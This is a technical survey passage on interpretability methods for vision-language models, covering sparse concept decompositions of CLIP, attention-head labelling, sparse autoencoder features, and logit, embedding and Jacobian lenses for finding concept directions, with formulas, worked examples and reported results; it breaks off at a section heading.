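In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) write an image's CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of text embeddings. The text comes from a dictionary of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public set of captioned images. They removed entries until no two had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

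The method first centres the image and phrase embeddings, using the dictionary's own mean for the phrases, and rescales every vector to length 1. Let z be the resulting image vector, c₁ to c_n the phrase vectors, and C the matrix with the phrase vectors as its columns. The ideal solution would be the shortest list of phrases whose weighted sum has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with z, for some small ε. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem:

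minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + … + w_n), with every w_i ≥ 0

The first term measures how far the weighted sum is from the image vector. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list, and Bhalla and colleagues chose values that left 5 to 20 phrases per image. The method needs no training, but the problem must be solved again for every new image.

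The weights cannot be negative because it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. Even when a word has a clear opposite, CLIP doesn't place the two in opposite directions, which would give a cosine of −1. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it. A word and the same word preceded by "not" still had a cosine of 0.61 after centring.

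Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions under which such a description would be exact: each image contains few concepts, CLIP encodes those concepts and ignores incidental details such as lighting, the embedding is a linear function of the concepts, and the image and text encoders give the same vector for the same concept. They don't claim that real models meet these conditions, but they ran a simple test of linearity. They placed two photographs in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the embedding of the combined image as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The average weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to an equal split, and the cosine between the fitted and actual embeddings was about 0.76. The sum therefore accounts for about 58 per cent of the embedding's squared length, and some of that comes from the component that all image embeddings share, so the embedding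 is only roughly additive even in this easy case.

### What the weights mean

SpLiCE does not change a phrase's direction, which is still its centred text embedding. It changes the reading. At the solution, every phrase with a positive weight satisfies

c_i · (z − Cw) = λ

and every phrase with zero weight has a product of at most λ. A phrase therefore needs to match what is left of the image after subtracting the whole weighted sum. If the weight on "yellow" is zero, the image may contain no yellow, or "lemon" may already account for it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this explanation for why nouns dominate their descriptions. In the same way, "zebra" could leave "striped" with no weight in a photograph full of stripes.

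This makes the weights better suited to summarising images than to detecting a particular attribute. For photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the average weights on "yellow" and "convertible" roughly followed the true share of such cars from year to year. That is good evidence that the weights can track trends across many images, but little evidence that a zero weight is correct for any one car.

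Bhalla and colleagues tested how much information a short list keeps by rebuilding each embedding from its phrases and using it to classify images by their class names. With 20 to 35 phrases per image, accuracy stayed at 0.96 on the simple object photographs of STL10 and fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.66, on the scenes of SUN397. It fell from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101 and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC2007, two other object datasets. With 512 phrases, as many as the embedding has dimensions, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.552, the same as with the original embeddings.

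Although classification works well, the rebuilt embeddings are not close to the originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than when the dictionary contained random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the phrases keep the meaning and leave out non-semantic noise. The classification results cannot establish this, because classification only requires the information that separates the listed classes. The missing part could also include concepts that the tests did not cover or that do not fit into two words, such as the ImageNet class "American Staffordshire terrier". Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably.

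### Why near-synonyms make the weights unstable

Users can add their own phrases to the dictionary, but a phrase that resembles an existing entry will compete with it. Suppose that "striped" and "stripes" have a cosine of g with each other and cosines of p₁ and p₂ with the image, and that no other phrase matters. When both weights are positive, the solution is

w₁ + w₂ = (p₁ + p₂ − 2λ) / (1 + g)

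w₁ − w₂ = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − g)

The second equation divides by 1 − g, which is small for near-synonyms. With g = 0.8, any difference between the two cosines becomes five times as large in the weights. The table shows the result for λ = 0.2.

| Cosine with "striped" | Cosine with "stripes" | Weight on "striped" | Weight on "stripes" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
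| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Between the first and last rows, each cosine changes by only 0.08, but all the weight moves from one word to the other. A slightly different crop of the same photograph could cause such a change. At a cosine of 0.9, the highest that Bhalla and colleagues allow, the factor is ten. If two phrases had identical vectors, every way of dividing the weight between them would fit equally well.

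The total weight on related phrases barely changes, so it is safer to read than the weight on any one phrase. Similarly, to remove information about glasses from face photographs, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights on both "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Weights from different dictionaries are also not comparable. For example, without "stripes" in the dictionary, the weight on "striped" in the third row would be 0.30 instead of 0.17.

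### Finding phrases for attention heads

An embedding can also be split according to which components of the network produced it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Each layer of such an encoder has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the running sum. CLIP takes the final vector of one special token, the class token, and multiplies it by a projection matrix P to get the image embedding. Apart from a normalisation step that Gandelsman and colleagues handle separately, the embedding is then a sum of contributions:

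x = P z₀ + P(a₁ + … + a_L) + P(m₁ + … + m_L)

Here z₀ is the class token's starting vector, and a_l and m_l are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer l add to it. An attention block itself consists of several heads. Each head takes a weighted sum of the token vectors and multiplies it by the head's own matrix W, so its contribution to the embedding is

c = P W (α₀z₀ + … + α_N z_N)

where the attention weights α add up to 1 and the z's are now the token vectors entering that layer. Every contribution lies in the space that images share with text, so a user can compare it with a phrase.

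Gandelsman and colleagues found that most contributions made little difference to accuracy. They tested this by replacing contributions with their averages over many images, which removes anything specific to one image. Averaging the contributions of all the MLP blocks lowered the large model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent, and averaging those of all attention blocks before the last four also had little effect. They therefore concentrated on the 64 heads in the last four layers. This analysis covers only direct contributions, but earlier layers also affect the embedding indirectly by changing the vectors that later heads receive.

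Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes one head at a time:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. Encode a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, which Gandelsman and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
3. Compute the dot product of each description with every recorded contribution, and the variance of these products across images.
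4. Choose the description with the highest variance.
5. Subtract the component along that description from all the contributions and all the remaining descriptions, then return to step 3.

The algorithm uses variance because a description that gives the same product for every image doesn't show what the head distinguishes. Step 5 keeps the list from filling with paraphrases. Suppose a head's outputs have variance 4 along one axis and, independently, variance 1 along another. Let "red" be (1, 0), "crimson" (0.9, 0.44) and "a circle" (0, 1). The three variances are 4, about 3.4 and 1, so the algorithm chooses "red" first. After it subtracts that direction, "crimson" shrinks to (0, 0.44), with a variance of about 0.2, so the algorithm chooses "a circle" next. A phrase can therefore be missing from a head's list even if the head responds strongly to it.

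For some heads, the descriptions shared an obvious theme. In the large model, one head had phrases about colours, another about numbers of objects, and others about shapes, letters, animals or places. The descriptions for a texture head included woven baskets, houndstooth patterns and quilted fabric. A user looking for "striped" could compare the phrase with that head's contribution alone, which should exclude much of the similarity due to zebras and grassland. The contribution also divides into one term per image patch, so the same comparison can show which parts of the image match. Gandelsman and colleagues used the patch terms of all the heads to separate objects from their backgrounds and labelled 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best earlier method they tested.

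Two tests suggest that the descriptions match what the heads represent. The model still reached 72.77 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when each of the 64 heads was restricted to the directions of 60 chosen descriptions and everything else was replaced with its average. The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that can mislead a classifier. Replacing the output of the heads labelled as location heads with its average raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Doing the same to ten random heads gave at most 57.7 per cent in five attempts.

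Many heads had no clear theme. They may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right descriptions, or several heads may be interpretable only as a group.

### Scoring how specialised the heads are

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TextSpan to the last four layers of six CLIP models. They labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest in the same style. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a label, so a low score means properties are tied to particular heads. Their association score is the share of heads with at least three descriptions that people judged to match the label.

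| Model size and patch width | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32 pixels | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Base, 32 pixels | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| Base, 16 pixels | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| Base, 16 pixels | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| Large, 14 pixels | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| Large, 14 pixels | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Both large models have lower entanglement and higher association than all the base models. The study's text describes OpenAI's large model as more entangled than its small ones, but the large model's entanglement score is lower. This is modest evidence about the effect of size, because there are only two large models and they also use smaller patches. Entanglement also depends on how broad the labels are. For example, labeling two heads "patterns" and "fabrics" gives a lower score than labeling both "textures".

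The association scores are more useful for a concept search. Even in the best model, 44 per cent of the heads had fewer than three matching descriptions, and in the worst, about 85 per cent did. A user who finds a texture head in one CLIP model cannot assume that another model has one.

### Learning the dictionary from activations

SpLiCE and TextSpan both start from a list of phrases. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations, without any phrases. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version, with an encoder and a decoder:

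f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, one for each learned feature. The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_n)

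which has the same two parts as the SpLiCE objective, an error in rebuilding and a penalty on the total. Developers usually limit the length of the decoder columns as well. Otherwise, the network could avoid the penalty by making the columns longer and the feature values smaller. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input.

Each feature has two vectors, which need not be parallel. Its row of the encoder matrix determines when it is active, and its column of the decoder matrix determines what it adds to the rebuilt activation. The feature's value is used to measure the concept, and the decoder column is usually used as the concept direction for steering. The encoder needs only one matrix multiplication per activation, whereas SpLiCE solves an optimisation problem for every image. The disadvantage is that the features have no names.

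### Features for images and features for text

An autoencoder trained on both image and text embeddings could learn features that represent the same concept in both. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings from each of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2). They scored each feature by dividing its average value on images by the sum of its averages on images and texts. A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, 0 means only texts do, and 0.5 means both do equally.

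In all four models, most features scored near 0 or 1. Features with intermediate scores accounted for little of the total activation. A user who runs "striped" through the text encoder and the autoencoder will therefore mostly find features that are inactive on every image.

This separation can occur even when the directions themselves do not represent modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each direction as a classifier to separate images from texts. The directions of the most active features often did this very well, but many others were close to chance. The autoencoder's selection step can explain how a feature with a near-chance direction still activates almost only for one modality. Suppose a feature must exceed 0.5 to be active, and striped images give it 0.55 while captions about stripes give it 0.45. Only the images activate the feature, even though the two values are close.

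The training method matters too, since Dhimoïla and colleagues found mostly shared directions when they rewarded their autoencoders for learning them. So the number of features that look specific to images or texts depends on the autoencoder as well as the model under study.

To connect image features with text features, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the Bridge Score. For image feature i and text feature j, with decoder vectors d_i and d_j, it is

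B_ij = E[f_i(image) × f_j(caption)] × (d_i · d_j)

The first factor is the average product of the two feature values over matching images and captions. The second is the similarity of the two directions. A high score requires both factors to be high. In one example, an image feature for surfboards had high scores with a group of text features for related descriptions.

To find image features for a phrase, one can encode the phrase, note which text features are active and pick the image features that have the highest Bridge Scores with them. But the average product also favours features that are active all the time. An image feature with value 1 on every picture and an unrelated text feature with value 1 on a tenth of captions have an average product of 0.1. Two features that have value 1 only on the same hundredth of image-caption pairs have an average product of 0.01, even though they match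 perfectly. Subtracting the product of the two features' separate averages would correct this, giving 0 for the first pair of features and 0.0099 for the second.

### Matching a phrase to a feature

The most direct way to match a phrase to a feature is to compute the cosine between the phrase's centred text embedding and each decoder vector, and take the feature with the highest value. This requires no images, but it only works directly if the autoencoder was trained on the final embeddings. If it was trained on an inner layer of the image encoder, multiplying the decoder vectors by the projection matrix P brings them into the shared space but leaves out the effect of the later layers.

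The cosine of a best match should also be compared with the value expected by chance. If 4,096 features were spread evenly over 1,152 dimensions, a phrase's highest cosine with any of them would be about 0.1. With 65,536 features it would be about 0.13, so larger dictionaries require higher thresholds.

Another approach is to run example images through the autoencoder and look for features that are more active on images with the concept than on others. This works at any layer and for models without a text encoder. Olson and colleagues used a version of it on DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. For each feature, they noted which ImageNet classes activated it, found the smallest category in WordNet (a hierarchy of word meanings) that contained all those classes, and computed what share of the category's classes the feature covered. Of 491,520 features across all layers, 479 covered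 more than 99 per cent of their category, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. In one late layer, individual features matched whales, warships and woodwind instruments. However, the 479 features are only 0.1 per cent of the total, and a feature that responds to a single class gets full coverage automatically.

### Searching for the smallest useful set of features

Looking for one best feature can fail when a concept is spread over several. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, presents a method that looks for a small set. He tested it on SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text, so the results are only indirect evidence about vision-language models. The method has these steps:

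1. Put the concept into 25 prompts and generate an image from each.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the image patches that show the concept.
3. Rank the features by their share of all activation inside the marked regions, minus their share inside the marked regions for other concepts.
4. Train a linear probe on the top k features to tell marked patches from unmarked ones. By binary search, find the smallest k, up to 64, at which the probe reaches 95 per cent of the accuracy of a probe on all features.
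5. Use further probes to choose how strongly to suppress or add the features.

A phrase is enough to start the search because a generator produces the example images. Comparing patches within the same image holds the style and much of the background constant. But all twenty concepts in Baker's tests were things such as bears, flames and towers, and it is less obvious which patches a segmentation model should mark for "angry".

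Baker compared ESSI with four other methods:

- SAeUron ranks features by a similar score over whole images, then generates many images to find the best number of features and the best strength.
- CASL trains a linear map from features to edits, using CLIP to judge whether the edited image looks more like the concept.
- Adaptive thresholding trains a series of probes and discards the features with the smallest coefficients at each step.
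- Optimal sparse probing, or OSP, searches for the best set of exactly k features for a linear classifier.

In the table, the removal score is the average of how often a classifier no longer recognises the removed object and how often it still recognises other objects. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's score for the added object divided by the change in its scores for other objects. The first column gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to choose features for one concept.

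| Method | Operations, trillions | Removal, strength from probes | Removal, strength from image search | Insertion, strength from probes | Insertion, strength from image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 27.8 | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 27.8 | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| OSP | 27.9 | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 250,000 | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
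| CASL | 56,300 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

ESSI chooses features with about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron, but adaptive thresholding and OSP need just as few. The reduction comes from training probes on stored activations instead of generating images. ESSI's best scores also rely on an image search to choose the strength, which adds 30,600 trillion operations, so reaching those scores takes only about eight times fewer operations than SAeUron. SAeUron still removes concepts best. CASL did poorly throughout, but Baker ran it on a different generator and different kinds of concept than the original work did.

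The insertion score uses the absolute size of each change, so an edit that made the image look less like the added object could score well. Baker also used a single random seed, so small differences between the first three methods may not be meaningful.

### When several features match, or none

If several features match, they can be combined into one direction. For insertion, Baker adds up the decoder vectors of the chosen features, each multiplied by the feature's average value:

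v = ν₁d₁ + … + ν_k d_k

This gives a single vector for steering, but it fixes the proportions of the features. If one feature responds to stripes on fabric and another to stripes on animals, v is a mixture that may fit neither. Keeping the features separate and counting the concept as present when any of them is active amounts to using a concept region.

The opposite problem, a concept with no matching feature, is harder to notice because these methods nearly always return something. Some decoder vector always has the highest cosine similarity, and if no set of features reaches ESSI's target, ESSI returns the largest set it allows. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how often concepts go missing. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on a late layer of CLIP's image encoder and labelled the features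 with CLIP-Dissect. This tool labels each feature with the phrase from a given list whose CLIP similarity to a set of images best follows the feature's activation. The researchers then counted how many phrases on each list were assigned to at least one feature.

| List of phrases | Phrases on the list | Share with a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of basic visual concepts | 1,197 | 96.3% |
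| VLG-CBM, related to ImageNet classes | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER, related to ImageNet classes | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The shares are rough because each feature gets exactly one label. A phrase that is always the second-best match counts as missing, and every feature gets a label even if no phrase fits it well. Many of the 20,000 common words probably don't describe anything visible. Still, between 27 and 45 per cent of the phrases related to ImageNet had no feature, even though the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet.

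Whether a concept gets a feature also depends on chance. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two runs to maximize the average cosine between partners. This average was 0.16 over all features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active features of each run, which account for about 99 per cent of all activation. These averages imply that the remaining 3,584 features had an average cosine of at most about 0.05 with their best partners, so they had practically no counterparts.

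The stable features represent common things such as "red" or "two women". Some of the unstable ones represent coherent but rare concepts, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. A user may therefore find a yak feature in one autoencoder but not in another trained on the same model. A missing feature is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept, since a linear probe or the text embedding may still find it.

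Kulkarni and colleagues add the missing concepts. They delete the features that score worst on their tests and train a second, smaller autoencoder alongside those that remain, with one unit for each concept on the user's list. CLIP's weights stay fixed. Across two vision-language models and an image generator, this raised on average their interpretability scores by 32.1 per cent and their steering scores by 14.5 per cent. Every listed concept gets a unit, but the original activations may represent some of those concepts poorly.

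### Checking a feature's label

People often name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. These images can show, for example, that the feature responds to some stripes, but not that it responds to all of them, because striped images that don't activate it are never selected. To check this, one can count how many labelled examples of the concept activate the feature. Olson and colleagues' coverage score does this for categories of objects.

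CLIP-Dissect avoids part of the problem by using a whole set of images. It also scores how well the label fits, and Kulkarni and colleagues use this score to measure interpretability. But when the features come from CLIP, a CLIP-based tool may repeat the model's mistakes. If CLIP confuses two textures, the same confusion may affect both the feature and the similarity scores, so the feature gets the wrong name. Images labelled by people provide a more independent test.

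Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether the feature affects a model's output. They used LLaVA, an adapter-based model that takes its image tokens from CLIP, and asked it to describe a plain white image in one word. They set one feature to a fixed high value in all the image tokens and compared the model's answer with the feature's label. If the label is "zebra", the answer should be close to that.

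They then divided the features according to whether each score was above or below its average:

| | Output matches label poorly | Output matches label well |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits images poorly | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Label fits images well | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8 per cent of features scored above average on both label fit and steering. If the two scores were unrelated, the expected share would be 17.0 per cent, since 38.7 per cent were above average on label fit and 43.9 per cent on steering. Of the features with well-fitting labels, 49 per cent also steered the output well, compared with 41 per cent of the others. A convincing set of top images is therefore a poor guide to whether adding a feature's direction will make the model mention the concept.

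## Finding a word's direction inside the language model

The language model in an adapter-based model processes words and image tokens in the same layers. A user can therefore compare the activation for the word "striped" with that for an image token from a zebra's flank, even though the model has no text encoder whose output they could compare with an image. Some methods run the word through the language model and record its activation. Others start at the output, with the word's row in the unembedding matrix, and work back to the layer of interest.

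### The word's own activation

The simplest recipe gives the model the word alone, as if a user had typed it, and records the activation at the word's position. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* does this in Gemma 3, then subtracts the mean activation of 100 baseline words, b₁ to b₁₀₀, which range from concrete ("gondola") to abstract ("knowledge"):

v = h("striped") − (h(b₁) + … + h(b₁₀₀)) / 100

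If the tokenizer splits a word, the recipe averages the activations of the pieces. Subtracting a baseline centres the word's activation. Image tokens need a separate baseline, so the paper uses the mean activation of the tokens of a plain grey image.

The recipe is adapted from Lindsey (2025), who used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word and recorded the activation at the last position before the model's reply. In early layers, little information about the word has reached that position, so recording at the word itself is better.

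Attention between words is causal, so each position receives information only from earlier positions. The word "crane" has the same activation in "a crane lifting steel" as in "a crane wading in a pond" because the words that distinguish the machine from the bird come after it. A user who wants the direction for the bird has to put the context before "crane" or record the activation at a later position.

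The baseline words also affect the result. If they are all nouns, the vector for "striped" will include whatever distinguishes adjectives from nouns. A baseline of other adjectives, such as "spotted" and "plain", would remove more of that difference.

### Minimal pairs

A more controlled baseline is a sentence that differs from the first only in the concept. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used 100 such pairs per concept. A language model proposed a list of subjects, and a fixed template turned each one into a pair such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The attribute comes last, so the final position has access to the whole sentence. Zeng and colleagues recorded the activation there and averaged the differences:

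v = [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (h₁₀₀⁺ − h₁₀₀⁻)] / 100

Subtracting the activation of one sentence in a pair from that of the other removes what both sentences add, including most of what is specific to the subject. Averaging the differences across pairs then reduces effects that depend on the combination of subject and emotion, such as the difference between a happy dog and a happy crowd. It doesn't reduce anything specific to the words "happy" and "sad", because every pair ends with them. At the input to the first layer, the vector is the embedding of "happy" minus that of "sad", whatever the subjects are. Including pairs with synonyms, such as "cheerful" and "gloomy", would vary the wording as well.

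Zeng and colleagues tested the recipe on unified multimodal models, where they also computed a difference vector for images by generating images and editing each one towards both poles. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. But the text and image difference vectors had a cosine of 0.47, far above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance, because subtracting within each modality removes the offset between text and images.

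For five of the eight concepts, the cosine between the text vector and the image vector was between 0.14 and 0.60. For size, distance and left versus right, it was around zero, although the text vector for size still steered image generation. A low cosine therefore doesn't justify discarding a text vector without testing it.

### Reading image tokens with the vocabulary

The unembedding matrix is a ready-made dictionary, with a vector w_t for every vocabulary entry t. The logit lens applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if that were the model's final activation:

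score of t = w_t · Norm(h)

Norm is the rescaling the model applies before computing its logits. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so some information may stay in the same coordinates from layer to layer, but early layers don't have to use the coordinates of the output.

The model also uses the final activation to predict the next token, which need not describe the current one. In one example from *LatentLens* (2026), the logit lens returned "potato" for an image token that the paper's method identified as a couch. The logit lens also often returned word fragments, punctuation or unrelated Chinese words. The paper's method, also called LatentLens, finds the pieces of text whose representations are closest to the image token's. For part of a church tower, it returned descriptions such as "large tower with clocks".

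The embedding lens uses the input embeddings instead, comparing h with the vector e_t that the language model receives when it reads word t:

score of t = cos(h, e_t)

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) introduced this version to find out what the image tokens contain when they enter the language model. The unembedding matrix is less suitable for that question because a match could reflect information that the language model added later.

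*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that both lenses mostly return the names of objects. A token from a yellow taxi is likely to give "taxi" even if it also contains information about the taxi's colour. A user can compare the scores of colour words alone, but the lens cannot separate the colour from the rest of the token. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) found that neither unembedding vectors nor word activations steered image tokens better than random vectors in the adapter-based model LLaVA-NeXT.

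### The direction that raises a word's score

The logit lens ignores the layers between the activation and the output. To include them, let F(h) be the final activation that the remaining layers compute from an earlier activation h, with the rest of the input fixed. The score of word t is

z_t = w_t · F(h)

Adding a small vector δ to h changes the final activation by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j measures how fast coordinate i of the final activation changes with coordinate j of h. The change in the word's score is therefore

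Δz_t ≈ w_t · Jδ = (Jᵀw_t) · δ

which gives the direction

v_t = Jᵀw_t

The dot product of v_t with a small vector δ of fixed length is largest when δ points in the same direction as v_t, so v_t is the direction that most raises the score of word t to first order. TCAV compares the same gradient with a direction found from images, whereas here the gradient itself is the concept direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how this method differs from the logit lens. Suppose w_t is (1, 0), so the word's score is the first coordinate of the final activation. Suppose the layers in between compute that coordinate as 0.1 times the first coordinate of h plus 0.9 times the second. Then v_t is (0.1, 0.9). For h = (0, 1), the logit lens gives a score of 0, even though this activation contributes 0.9 to the word's final score. The two methods agree if J is the identity matrix.

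J need not be square, so h can come from the vision encoder, where activations often have a different width. One backward pass from a word's score gives v_t directly. Computing the full J takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the final activation, or 2,560 passes per image in Qwen3-VL-4B.

The same derivation predicts that adding αv_s to raise the score of word s also changes the score of word t by about α(v_t · v_s). If the vectors for "striped" and "zebra" point in similar directions, steering towards "striped" will also make the model more likely to mention zebras.

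### From one Jacobian to a lens

The Jacobian depends on the input, so a direction computed from one photograph may reflect that photograph's context. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens for language models in July 2026 to find directions that apply across contexts. As Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, define it, the lens sums the Jacobians from one position to itself and all later positions, then averages over positions p and inputs:

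J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_final,p′ / ∂h_ℓ,p, summed over p′ ≥ p

The sum includes later positions because an activation may influence words the model produces much later. Users then score an activation with w_t · Norm(J_ℓ h). *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the normalisation as a learned gain for each coordinate, followed by division by one positive number. That number is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With the gains included in w_t, this score ranks words in the same order as v_t · h.

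Averaging derivatives from many inputs could produce a matrix that fits none of them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains when averaging works by using a version of Stein's lemma to connect the averaged Jacobian with the best linear readout. If h has a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of a smooth function of h is exactly the matrix that best predicts the function's value from h by least squares. The match is only approximate for real activations because they are not Gaussian, particularly when image and text tokens form separate clusters. It may also be worse for images if the lens was fitted on text.

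On image tokens, the choice of lens can change the conclusion. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, to test whether its vision encoder and adapter already supply recognisable concepts. With the Jacobian lens, tokens covering a dog gave "dog" from layer 12 and tokens covering grass gave "grass", whereas the logit lens had led to the opposite conclusion.

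*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* extends the Jacobian lens to both the vision encoder and the language model of an adapter-based model. For the vision encoder, it computes derivatives through the adapter and the entire language model. Within the language model, it averages image, text and template tokens separately and gives the three averages equal weight, because the far more numerous image tokens would otherwise dominate. The method also subtracts the mean activation over a set of reference photographs. Without this centring, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for almost every picture.

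The paper also represents a concept by several words. When Qwen3-VL-8B was about to name the country of a Canadian flag, the ten highest-ranked tokens included "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. A second procedure takes the activation for this flag, subtracts the average activation for other flags, and rebuilds the difference as a weighted sum of the vectors v_t, much as SpLiCE does with text embeddings. The word "maple" had the third-largest weight but ranked only 116th by score, so a list of the top-ranked words would have missed it.

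To find attributes, the researchers compared only the scores of colour words at each patch. In a kitchen scene, this placed "yellow" on a banana, "red" on an apple and "blue" on a bowl. Results for materials were more scattered.

These readouts also need a control for information in the question. In one example about a skateboarding trick, most of the information came from the question, since the correct word, "grind", ranked ninth in the whole vocabulary even when the picture was blank and the text didn't name the trick.

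### Using a question to choose the attribute

De Senneville and colleagues turn this influence of the question to their advantage. Their method, Decoder-as-a-Probe or DaP, computes the Jacobian while the model answers a question about one attribute. To find a direction for "yellow", the steps are as follows:

1. Ask "Which word best describes the color of the taxi?", request a one-word answer, and start the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token is the answer.
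2. Mark the image tokens that cover the object. De Senneville and colleagues use the object's bounding box.
3. Compute the Jacobian from the average of these tokens to the activation that produces the answer.
4. Repeat this for several images and average the results.
5. Multiply the transposed Jacobian by the unembedding row for "yellow".

Step 3 needs two assumptions, because the model receives many image tokens and each has its own Jacobian, J_i. If the tokens change from x_i to x_i′, the final activation changes by approximately

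J₁(x₁′ − x₁) + … + J_N(x_N′ − x_N)

The first assumption is that background tokens don't affect the answer, so their terms are zero. The second is that each of the m tokens on the object has an equal effect, so J_i = J/m. The sum then reduces to J(x̄′ − x̄), where x̄ is the average of the object's tokens.

After averaging over images, let x̄₀ be the mean of x̄ and let b be the mean activation that produces the answer. The approximate score for word t is

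z_t = w_t · b + w_t · J(x̄ − x̄₀)

For open questions, the method uses the activation from the second-to-last layer. Language models tend to make the last layer's activations almost identical for all inputs that lead to the same answer. The output then behaves like a step function, flat almost everywhere, so its derivatives are noisy. Using the second-to-last layer instead of the last raised average accuracy on colours, materials, shapes and activities from 61.9 to 75.5 per cent.

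The term w_t · b, called the bias, doesn't depend on the image being tested. It favours common words and answers that occurred in the fitting images. In one test, the bias alone made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red", and "gray" 49 times as likely as "silver". The image-dependent term was too weak to overcome such differences, so de Senneville and colleagues dropped the bias:

z_t = w_t · J(x̄ − x̄₀) = v_t · (x̄ − x̄₀)

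Scoring words without the bias has the same form as reading any other concept direction from centred activations. But when every word in the vocabulary can be an answer, the top word for a question about colour may be "taxi". The bias indicates which words could answer the question, so the method uses it as a gate, keeping only the 200 words with the highest values of w_t · b, or 5,000 when the question asks for an object's name. It then ranks those words without the bias.

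The table shows the percentage of the time that the highest-ranked word was the model's own answer. Seen concepts are the ones that the images used for fitting were chosen to show.

| Scoring | Attributes, seen | Attributes, unseen | Object names, seen | Object names, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without bias | 13.3 | 14.7 | 16.3 | 24.2 |
| Bias added to the score | 35.9 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| Bias used as a gate | 32.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 | 38.2 |

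Adding the bias helps with seen attributes but makes unseen answers much harder to reach. The gate avoids most of this loss. It still matches the model's exact answer only about a third of the time, although some misses are close, such as "vehicle" for "car". The model's answer is among DaP's top five words in 52 to 65 per cent of cases.

### How accurately it reads

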